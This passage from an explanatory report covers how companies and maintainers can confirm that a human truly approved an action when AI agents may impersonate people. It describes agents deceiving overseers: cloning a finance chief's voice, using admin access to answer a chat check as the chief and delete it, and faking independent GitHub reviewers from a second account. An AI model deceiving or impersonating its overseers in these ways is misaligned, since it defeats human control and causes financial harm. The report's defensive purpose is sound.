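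When a model in a simulation says that the people are fake, it is correct, and deceiving a fictional reviewer harms no one. Nobody has solved this problem, and Anthropic admits that it can't remove it from its replications. It argues that a model which treats harmful acts as acceptable in simulations is still dangerous if it can't reliably recognise a simulation, and Mythos 5 plainly couldn't. I find that persuasive for Mythos 5, but less so for newer models, which were more willing to accept that the systems in the incident records were real.

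Staged tests are therefore most useful for comparisons within one scenario, such as whether a reminder or a way out makes deception rarer. They can also show that a behaviour is possible.

### A low risk, for the wrong reason

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

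METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Limited capability is a good reason to doubt that an agent could cause a catastrophe, but a weak reason to doubt that it could fool an accounts manager. A catastrophe would probably take a long series of successful deceptions against people and systems built to catch them. The £180,000 payment takes one convincing message, which agents can already write. Limited capability may not keep preventing larger harms, either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might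 change suddenly as models grow.

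## How can an overseer check who is speaking?

The accounts manager in the payments example can't reliably tell by listening whether the finance chief recorded the voice message, and detection software makes too many mistakes to settle the question. But the manager can check things that are harder to fake than a voice, such as who answers when they call the finance chief's own phone.

### Calling back on a known number

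An out-of-band check confirms a request through a second channel that the requester did not choose and does not control. The simplest kind is a call-back, in which the manager ends the conversation, finds the finance chief's number in a source that predates the request, and calls it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Phishing attacks*, advises organisations to verify all important email requests through a second type of communication, such as a phone call, a text message or a meeting. The FBI gives similar advice in an IC3 alert of 19 December 2025, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*. It tells people to find the supposed sender's phone number independently and call it. If someone they know well writes from a new number or app, they should confirm the new details through a platform they have already verified. The impersonators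 in that campaign asked their targets to move to an encrypted messaging app almost immediately.

A call-back takes a few minutes and works against cloned voices, faked video and emails in the finance chief's name, however good the fake is. The manager has to place the call, because an incoming call that seems to be from the finance chief could be part of the deception. The manager should also name the supplier and the sum. A busy finance chief who is asked whether "the supplier is fine" may say yes while thinking of a different supplier.

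The check fails if nobody can reach the finance chief. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Business email compromise* describes scam emails that exploit this by claiming that an executive can't make a phone call. A company therefore needs a rule for such cases, such as holding the payment or letting a named deputy decide.

Call-backs are also weak against invented people. If the agent supplies an auditor's letter with a phone number on it, it may have arranged who or what answers. Call-backs also don't help if a forged approval goes straight to the payment system, because the manager has no reason to call anyone.

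### Code words and personal questions

A code word is a secret that two people agree on in advance, preferably face to face. The FBI recommends code words for families, and colleagues can use them too. A code word takes almost no effort to set up and stops any impostor who doesn't know it, even one with a perfect voice clone.

The word stops being secret once someone uses it where the agent can see or hear it. If an AI tool transcribes the company's calls, the first use puts the word in a transcript that the agent may be able to search. A printed list of single-use words avoids this. An impostor might also pose as the manager to get the word from the real finance chief. To prevent that, the manager and the finance chief can agree that only the person who made a request says the word, so a finance chief who has requested nothing would know not to give it.

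Personal questions need no preparation, and one reportedly defeated the attempted fraud at Ferrari. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, 2023 guidance from the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, lists known personal details, one-time PINs and biometrics as ways to confirm identity during a live conversation. It also recommends liveness tests, which check that a real person is in front of the camera.

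A company's own agent may be able to answer questions that would stump a criminal, because it may have read the answers in the finance chief's email. It is better to ask about something that was never recorded in a company system, such as what the overseer and the finance chief talked about in the lift. The real finance chief may have forgotten, so an overseer who hears a wrong answer should call back rather than accuse the caller.

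An impostor can also avoid the question. The US agencies describe a case from May 2023 in which someone posing as an executive moved from a poor-quality audio call to a video meeting, then blamed the bad connection and suggested switching to text. The target became suspicious and broke off contact when the impostor pressed for money. A manager should treat a broken connection as a failed check, even though most are innocent.

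### Meeting in person, or waiting

Meeting the finance chief in person rules out synthetic media. This is easy when the chief works down the corridor and impractical when the chief is in another country. But even one meeting can make later checks safer, because the overseer and the chief can exchange phone numbers and code words without using any company system.

Meeting a stranger establishes much less. The manager has never seen the outside auditor, so a person who arrives with a business card could be an actor. In the US telecommunications fraud case, the defendants allegedly found someone to pose as a former employee. An agent would also have to recruit a person, which is harder than generating a voice but possible if the agent can send messages and make payments.

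A waiting period delays an unusual request by a fixed time, whoever seems to have made it. The company might hold every first payment to a new supplier for a day. The closest official advice is probably in *Business email compromise*, which the NCSC produced with the National Crime Agency. It tells staff to be suspicious of veiled threats that demand urgent action.

A delay exposes a fake only if somebody checks during it. Suppose the payment has a 10% chance each day of coming up in conversation with the real finance chief. A one-day wait would catch 10% of fakes, and a five-day wait about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). An automatic notice to the finance chief's own phone would probably catch more within an hour. Time alone was not enough in the Arup case, where the employee spent up to a week making transfers.

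The wait means some suppliers get paid late. The company will also face pressure to skip it in emergencies, but fraudulent requests are usually presented as emergencies, so the exception would let many of them through. A second person could decide on exceptions instead.

### When the agent can use both channels

Suppose the company lets its agent read the finance chief's email and send messages from the chief's real address. The agent also has an administrator's account on the company chat system and can post there as any user. It emails the manager as the chief and asks for the £180,000 to be released.

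The manager checks by asking over chat, "Did you just email me about a payment?" The agent reads the question before the finance chief does, replies "Yes, please go ahead" from the chief's account, and deletes the exchange from the chief's view. The manager has used two types of communication, as the NCSC advises, but the agent wrote both messages. The check has made things worse by making the manager more confident that the email is real.

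An agent with less access can still interfere with the check.

| What the agent can do in the second channel | What may happen when the manager checks there |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The finance chief sees the question and denies sending the request |
| Read messages | The chief can still deny it, but the agent learns that the manager is checking and sees any code word |
| Delete or hide messages | The chief never sees the question, and the manager may take silence for consent |
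| Post as the finance chief | The agent answers the question itself |
| Edit the staff directory or call forwarding | The manager's phone call goes to a number the agent chose |

A false message is more convincing when it appears alongside real ones. The Isle of Man's cyber agency describes criminals who forward old emails stolen in earlier hacks and add a payment request, so that the recipient sees a real history and believes the new message. An agent with access to the mailbox could add its own request to a real thread.

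Email, chat, video meetings and office phones often depend on the same login system, and an agent with administrator rights over that system may control all of them. So the company should find out which accounts the agent can use before choosing a second channel. A mobile phone that the company's systems don't manage is a better choice, as long as the agent also can't access the manager's copy of the number.

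### What does a signed recording prove?

A company can also check the recording's content provenance, which is a record of where the file came from and how it has changed. The main standard for these records is Content Credentials, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body.

When a camera or program that supports the standard creates a file, it also records details such as which device or AI tool made the file. It links this record to the file with a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can later check whether the signed record still matches the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three results of this check.

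| Result | What it means | What the manager still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The record is intact and the signer is on C2PA's list | Whether the content is true |
| Valid | The record is intact, but the signer may not be on the list | Whether to believe the signer |
| No credentials found | The file never had a record, or lost it | Where the file came from |

A trusted result does not prove that the finance chief spoke. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. If a voice-recording app signed the message, the manager learns which app handled it, but not whether the app recorded a person or a loudspeaker.

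Faked video sent through a virtual camera creates a similar problem. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that signing software on an untrusted device can't verify that the picture came from the camera's sensor, so it will sign a fake. Young and colleagues argue that trustworthy capture requires a protected area in the device's hardware. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a depth check to distinguish a solid subject from a picture on a screen.

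A genuine recording can also mislead. If the finance chief once said "Yes, that's fine, pay them" about another supplier, the agent could attach that recording unaltered, and its signature would still be valid. The date might reveal the deception, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an attacker can replace a file's timestamp without C2PA's checking tools detecting the change. To authorise this payment, the finance chief would have to sign the exact supplier and sum, which is a different kind of signature from the one on a recording.

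Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses. A photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still showed the signature as valid while another showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures or legal evidence, which would seem to include a £180,000 payment.

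### What does a missing signature mean?

C2PA advises caution with files that lack credentials. But NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with British, Canadian and Australian agencies, warns that missing credentials should not automatically make a file less trustworthy, since people may leave them out for privacy or because their equipment doesn't support them. Taking a screenshot can also remove them.

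The right advice for a company depends on how many of its genuine recordings are signed. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 1% chance that a voice message is fake, and that fakes never have a trusted signature. A missing signature leaves that chance at about 1% if only 2% of genuine messages are signed, but raises it to about 17% if 95% are. A company could therefore make a missing signature informative by having its executives sign every recording. The NSA makes the related point that consistent signing makes it harder to pass off a fake as someone's genuine work.

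Few companies are likely to be close to 95%. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Passing also provides limited assurance. Golaszewski and colleagues report that certification relies mostly on what companies report about themselves.

Content credentials are best supported for photographs. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that Google's Pixel 10 phones would add credentials to every picture taken with their camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added them only to pictures with AI edits, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Sony's service for photographers and creators covered only still images as of December 2026. The C2PA standard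 also covers common audio files, and in February C2PA (2026) announced support for live video and plain text documents. But an office chat system won't necessarily sign voice files just because the standard supports them.

New labelling laws in the EU and California may increase adoption of C2PA. AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* calls C2PA the leading way to comply, although neither law mentions it by name. The article also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated they will adopt it. A label identifying content as AI-generated would help the manager if the agent used a commercial service and left the label in place, but an agent that runs a free voice model on its own computer may produce no label.

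Text is the largest gap, because the AI agents described earlier that impersonated people all did so in writing. Young and colleagues explain that secure records work for text only inside structured files such as PDFs, and that paraphrasing can remove watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content. The February update extends the records to plain text files, but a chat message or code comment usually reaches its reader without a record.

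### Proving that someone is human

A maintainer on GitHub may never have met a contributor, and so has no known number to call and has had no chance to agree on a code word. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are.

An issuer, perhaps a government office, first checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. It then issues a credential, which the person keeps on a device. When a website requires proof, the device shows cryptographically that it holds a genuine credential, without revealing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. It can limit each person to one account, but it can't match that person's pseudonym with one on another site, even with the issuer's help.

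Adler and colleagues based the idea on their belief that AI systems could not pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography. Their scheme makes large numbers of fake accounts hard to create, because each one needs another credential.

World ID, the best-known scheme already in use, applies a similar idea. People look into a device called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and checks that they haven't registered before. An app on their phone can then prove that they are a unique human without giving their name.

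Neither scheme shows whether the speaker is the finance chief. A criminal is human and can hold a valid credential, and an employee can let an agent use theirs. The credential also doesn't show who wrote a message, because a person can unlock an account and let an agent type. Inside a company, where the manager already knows the finance chief is human, a personhood credential adds little.

Critics object that such schemes threaten privacy and anonymity. If many websites require a credential, someone who can't get one, or doesn't trust the issuer, may be shut out of public discussion. Supporters reply that the pseudonyms protect users better than uploading a passport to every website would. They seem right about what each website learns, but the issuer may still know who has a credential and could refuse or revoke one. Having several issuers reduces this power but lets one person collect several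 credentials, and so perhaps open three accounts on a website that accepts three issuers.

Another objection to biometric schemes is that people can't replace their irises if the data leaks. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, then called Worldcoin, to temporarily stop collecting data there. World's developers reply that they delete the original images and don't need names. Adler and colleagues' proposal doesn't require biometrics. An issuer could check documents in person instead, but people without documents would then need another way to qualify.

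### Are two reviewers two people?

In AISI's test, one agent posted from two GitHub accounts and used one to thank the other for its "independent verification". If GitHub had required each account to have a personhood credential from the same issuer, the agent would have needed credentials from two people. It could have tried to borrow or buy them, but it could not have invented a reviewer just by creating a new username.

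Two credentials would show that two humans had registered, but not that they were independent of each other. They might be friends, employees of the same supplier, or people who had each read only the agent's summary. Separate video calls wouldn't establish independence either, and an agent with good enough tools might generate both faces. Accounts with long histories are somewhat better evidence, though an agent can build a history over several months.

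An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the reviewers. The maintainer can ask a developer who has worked on the project for years. The accounts manager can pick an audit firm from the company's existing list, ring its published number and ask for someone to look at the supplier. The agent would then have to impersonate a particular person on a channel it did not choose. The reviewer should also get the evidence from a source other than the agent, for the same reason a second approver should.

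A maintainer can give an unknown account's approval no weight but still investigate a specific warning from one. Ignoring all strangers would go too far, because Demir was a stranger to the project and was right. An agent could invent objectors to slow a project down, but a false warning usually wastes some time, while a false endorsement can put malicious code into a release.

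## How can a system know that a human approved this exact action?

A manager who doubts a message can call the finance chief, but a payment system can't. It releases the £180,000 when it finds a record of the manager's approval, so the company has to decide what counts as a record. An agent can easily produce a message or a click, but a signed approval is much harder to fake because it requires a cryptographic key that the agent cannot use. A manager can still sign for the wrong reasons.

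### Why a sentence in a chat is not consent

Suppose a second AI agent makes the company's payments and finds the sentence "The manager has approved this" in its chat. The sentence may have come from the manager, the first agent, or someone who hid it in an invoice. The second agent also can't tell from the sentence which account should receive the money, or whether somebody has already used the approval for another payment.

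The second agent could question whoever claims to be the manager, but language models are unreliable at this. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers. None accepted the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that only a real developer could answer, replied using public information and detailed engineering explanations, and had the model judge the replies.

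| Model | Did it set a test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No, because it could not check the answers | Could not verify |
| ChatGPT | Yes, but only as a test of knowledge | Could not verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Accepted the claim |

Some of the questions concerned secret datasets or internal tools, so the models had no access to the right answers. Three of them accepted replies that merely sounded expert, and Qwen welcomed the user back to the development team.

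The verdicts did not lead to any extra access. Qwen and Mistral said that a verified developer got none, and Llama still refused to reveal server names or passwords. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model, so the experiment shows that this mistake can happen but not how often it does.

The mistake becomes dangerous if an application saves the verdict. The next agent to read a memory note saying "role: finance chief, status: verified" could take it as an established fact. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but they recommend that only a component outside the model be able to change a user's verified identity.

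A click on "approve" in a logged-in browser is better evidence than a statement of approval, but some agents operate browsers themselves. A paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, describes such an agent's actions as nearly impossible to tell from the user's (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*). People also commonly share their passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If an agent clicked "approve" in the manager's account, the company's log would name the manager as the person who clicked.

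### A signed approval for one payment

Before requesting a signed approval, the payment system writes the payment in a fixed format, with the same fields in the same order every time, because a computer treats "£180,000" and "GBP 180000.00" as different text. The details here are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay a supplier |
| Payee | Northgate Fittings Ltd, account ending 4471 |
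| Amount | GBP 180000.00 |
| Invoice | 20317 |
| Approver | Accounts manager |
| One-time number | A long random number that no other request uses |
| Expires | 15 minutes after the request |

A hash of this record then serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a record of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it practically impossible to find a second record with the same hash.

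The manager reads the record on a device that the agent can't alter, such as a phone that the company's systems don't manage or a small signing device with its own screen. The device has to receive the whole record and compute the hash itself. If it received only the hash, the manager would see 64 meaningless characters and would have to rely on a laptop to display the record they stand for.

If the manager agrees, they unlock the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and a chip inside it signs the hash. The chip uses a private key, a secret number that never leaves it. The payment system holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them:

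signature = Sign(private key, hash of the record)

Verify(public key, hash of the record, signature) = valid or invalid

Before paying, the system recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to make and checks that the signature is valid for that hash. It also checks that the approval's one-time number has not been used before, that the approval has not expired, and that the manager may approve payments of that kind and size.

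The system should mark the one-time number as used and release the money in a single operation. If it did these separately, two copies of the approval arriving at the same moment might both pass.

| What the agent tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| It submits a cloned voice saying "I approve" | The signature check, because a recording of a voice is not a valid signature |
| It resubmits last month's approval for the same supplier | The freshness check, because the one-time number has already appeared |
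| It obtains a signature for a £400 payment and attaches it to the £180,000 one | The hash, because the two payments have different hashes |
| It keeps a signed approval until circumstances have changed | The expiry time |
| It gets a junior colleague to sign | The scope check |

A cloned voice can still persuade the manager to give a genuine signature, as in the payments example, where the manager believes the message is from the finance chief. The company can prevent this by also requiring the finance chief's signature whenever the manager relies on the finance chief's word. The voice message would then carry no authority, and the agent would have to deceive the finance chief as well.

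The method also depends on who can edit the list of public keys. An agent that can register its own key under the manager's name doesn't need to steal the manager's. The company should therefore keep the keys and spending limits in a system that the agent can't change, and register new keys in person. If a help desk replaced lost keys after a phone call, the agent could use the cloned voice to get its own key registered.

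### Which proposals identify the agent, and which the human?

A payment system may be able to verify that a request came from the company's own agent without being able to verify that a person approved it. Many proposals for "agent identity" deal mainly with verifying which agent sent the request.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose using three tokens, which are digital records that a service can verify. One identifies the user and one identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which links the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one online service act for a user at another, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is.

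This delegation token normally covers a range of future actions. The accounts manager might sign one that lets the agent pay invoices of up to £50,000. The token would show that the agent may make a £20,000 payment, but the £180,000 payment would still need its own approval.

An agent with that token could still split the £180,000 into four payments of £45,000, each within the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks both the size of each transaction and the running total. It reserves the amount before issuing a single-use permission, so two simultaneous payments can't both spend the same remaining budget.

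Someone also has to translate the manager's wishes into exact rules. South and colleagues consider plain-language permissions too ambiguous to enforce on their own, since people may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They suggest having a language model turn the instruction into formal rules for the user to review. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. But if a model has translated "pay our regular suppliers" too broadly, the cryptography will enforce looser limits than the manager intended.

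The OpenID Foundation's work on agents also favours delegation. South recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that their actions can be distinguished in the log. An agent can request consent during a long task through Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an existing standard that sends a request to the user's own device. This is a second channel, but the agent can supply the message that explains the request. The payment system should write that message, because a deceptive agent could describe the £180,000 payment as a routine renewal.

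The OpenID Foundation's proposals are still developing. Its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) reports that one of the foundation's groups submitted recommendations to the US government in March.

Payment protocols come closer to a signed approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. South describes an intent mandate, which records a general instruction such as buying office chairs for under £2,000, and a cart mandate, which records approval of a particular purchase. A hash ties these records to the transaction's contents.

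However, a valid cart mandate doesn't always mean that a person saw the purchase. For tasks that the user has authorised in advance, the agent can generate the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the intent mandate's conditions. This is convenient for purchases such as office chairs, but an overseer who wants to approve each large payment has to disallow it. *Provable Authority* also cites work that adds single-use checks to AP2, because copies of a mandate could otherwise be accepted when several requests arrive together. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is instead meant to authenticate agents to merchants.

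A passkey authenticates a person with a cryptographic key, which they unlock with a fingerprint, face or PIN to log in to a website. An ordinary login prompt shows the site's name but not the payment, so it can't prove that the manager agreed to the payment, only that the manager was there. Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, adds a window where the browser itself shows the payee and amount, and the person's key signs both.

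Many passkeys also sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, so a company that wants a key to stay in one chip has to choose a type that doesn't sync. Small USB security keys usually keep the key in one place, but most have no screen, so the manager still has to trust the computer's display. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is considering how to give agents their own authenticators and link them to users, but NIST said in August that this work was still in its early phases.

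NIST has so far raised more questions about this than it has answered. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), it asks how to link an agent's identity to that of a human who must approve a step, and how to trace the agent's actions back to that approval. The planned project covers agents inside organisations and initially excludes unknown agents from outside, so it would help the accounts manager before it helped a maintainer on GitHub.

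*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper attracted over 600 formal responses. NIST continued the work in October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE is still seeking comments to help shape a project description, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for "super intelligence".

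| Proposal | Identifies the agent? | Authenticates the human? | Covers one exact action? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | Yes | Usually a range of actions | Research proposal |
| OpenID tokens naming user and agent | Yes | Yes | Usually a range of actions | Under development |
| CIBA | As a client program | Yes | Only if the request describes it accurately | Existing standard |
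| AP2 cart mandate | Not its main purpose | Yes, if the user signs | Yes | Published protocol, with proposed additions |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Not its main purpose | No | Industry protocol |
| Ordinary passkey login | No | Yes | No | Widely used |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | No | Yes | Yes, for payee and amount | Draft web standard |
| NIST project | Planned | Under study | Under study | Collecting comments |

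A company doesn't have to wait for all of these. It can let its agent make small payments under a delegation and require a person to sign the exact details of any payment above £50,000.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from several people. The signers used hardware devices to protect their private keys, and the thieves did not steal those keys.

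The signers were approving what looked like a routine transfer on a web page run by Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. The page showed the routine transfer but sent a different transaction to the signers' devices, which displayed technical data rather than a plain description. This transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. After the last signature, they emptied the wallet.

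Sygnia, a security company that investigated for Bybit, reported that the altered code was written to act only on particular wallets, including Bybit's. The thieves removed it about two minutes after the transaction went through. Anyone who tested the page with another wallet, or inspected it later that day, would have seen nothing wrong.

The signatures were valid for the transaction that went through, so the failure was in the display, not the cryptography. Asking more people to sign didn't help because they all relied on the same false page instead of checking the transaction independently.

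No AI agent took part in the theft, but one could exploit the same weakness. Companies increasingly use agents to write their internal software. If an agent that requests payments, or one working with it, can change the approval page, the page might show £1,800 while the manager signs for £180,000. A separate device that reads the record directly would reveal the difference, as long as the manager looks at its screen.

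This protection works best for actions that fit on a small screen. A person can check one payee and one amount, but not a payroll file with 4,000 lines or a large code change. For the larger ones, a signature proves that the reviewer approved a particular file, but not that they understood it. A company can have a program outside the agent's control look for unusual entries, or it can delay actions that change who controls an account.

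### When the signer is wrong

Even an accurate screen can't show the manager whether Northgate Fittings delivered any goods. If the agent has forged the delivery note, the manager may read every field correctly and still sign. If the agent changed the supplier's bank details a week earlier, the screen will accurately show that the payment is going to account 4471, but that account isn't the supplier's. To catch this, the manager would have to compare the account number with one from another source, such as an old contract or a call to the supplier.

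People who sign many requests also stop reading them, as the experiments on approval fatigue showed. NIST compares this with an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one, and adds that approving by reflex undermines the accountability that approval should provide. A signature can make this worse, because the company then has strong proof that the manager agreed to something they never read. It may blame the manager for a system that required too many signatures.

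To reduce the number of approval requests, South suggests letting routine actions proceed under fixed rules and sending only unusual or risky ones to a person's device. Someone still has to decide which actions are risky, and South and colleagues point out that mistakes either flood the user with requests or let a critical action through. The agent shouldn't make that decision, since it could label its own payment as routine.

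A rule that a manager must approve, for example, any new supplier and any payment above £50,000 is crude, but an agent can't get around it by arguing. The limit should apply to the total paid to a supplier over several weeks as well as to each payment. The company can adjust it until the manager gets few enough requests to read properly.

### Could an agent forge the signature itself?

A signature can become insecure if someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind it, and methods that once seemed safe have failed. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. An agent that could do this with two payment records could get the manager to sign the harmless one, then attach the signature to the other.

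In the worst case, an agent would compute the manager's private key from the public one. It could then sign as the manager from anywhere, and the payment system would accept the signature. A large enough quantum computer could break the most widely used signature algorithms in this way, although nobody is known to have built one. In August 2024, NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist such computers and include two for signatures.

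This is a reason to buy approval systems whose signature algorithm can be changed without replacing every device, and to ask suppliers when they will support the post-quantum standards. In the meantime, a signature is still far better evidence of approval than a chat message.

An expired approval can't release another payment, but someone who later breaks the algorithm could forge a backdated approval to excuse a payment that nobody approved. The company can guard against this by recording the hash of each approval on receipt in a log that the agent can't edit. A forged approval would then have no matching entry.

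### What do the EU and California require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

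Article 14 does not require a signed approval or a person's consent to every action. South argues that approving every autonomous action would be impossible. Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

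Signed approvals could help a company show that a particular person made a decision. But a signature from someone who saw false information on the screen, or had eight seconds to decide, would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

The payments agent is probably outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement, but not paying a company's suppliers. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list. A company with a high-risk system needs to check which date now applies.

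EU payment law is closer to the method described here. For most remote electronic payments, banks must show the payer the amount and the payee, and must use an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The UK has similar rules. There are exemptions, including one for some secure corporate payment systems. The rules concern what the bank's customer authorises, so a bank can follow them without knowing that the company's own policy also required the finance chief's consent.

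California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

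A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The deception clause covers only deception of the company that developed the model. It might apply if an agent at an AI company forged an engineer's approval to switch off its own monitoring. AISI had not designed its test to provoke deception, so the clause's exception for evaluations might not have applied. But the clause probably still wouldn't cover that test, because the agent deceived a software project's developers.

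The agent in the payments example deceives a customer's employee, and £180,000 is far below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic financial damage. The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, but only for high-risk systems. The company might have to tell its bank, its auditors or a financial regulator about the payment, but neither AI law would normally require anyone to report that the agent had cloned the finance chief's voice.
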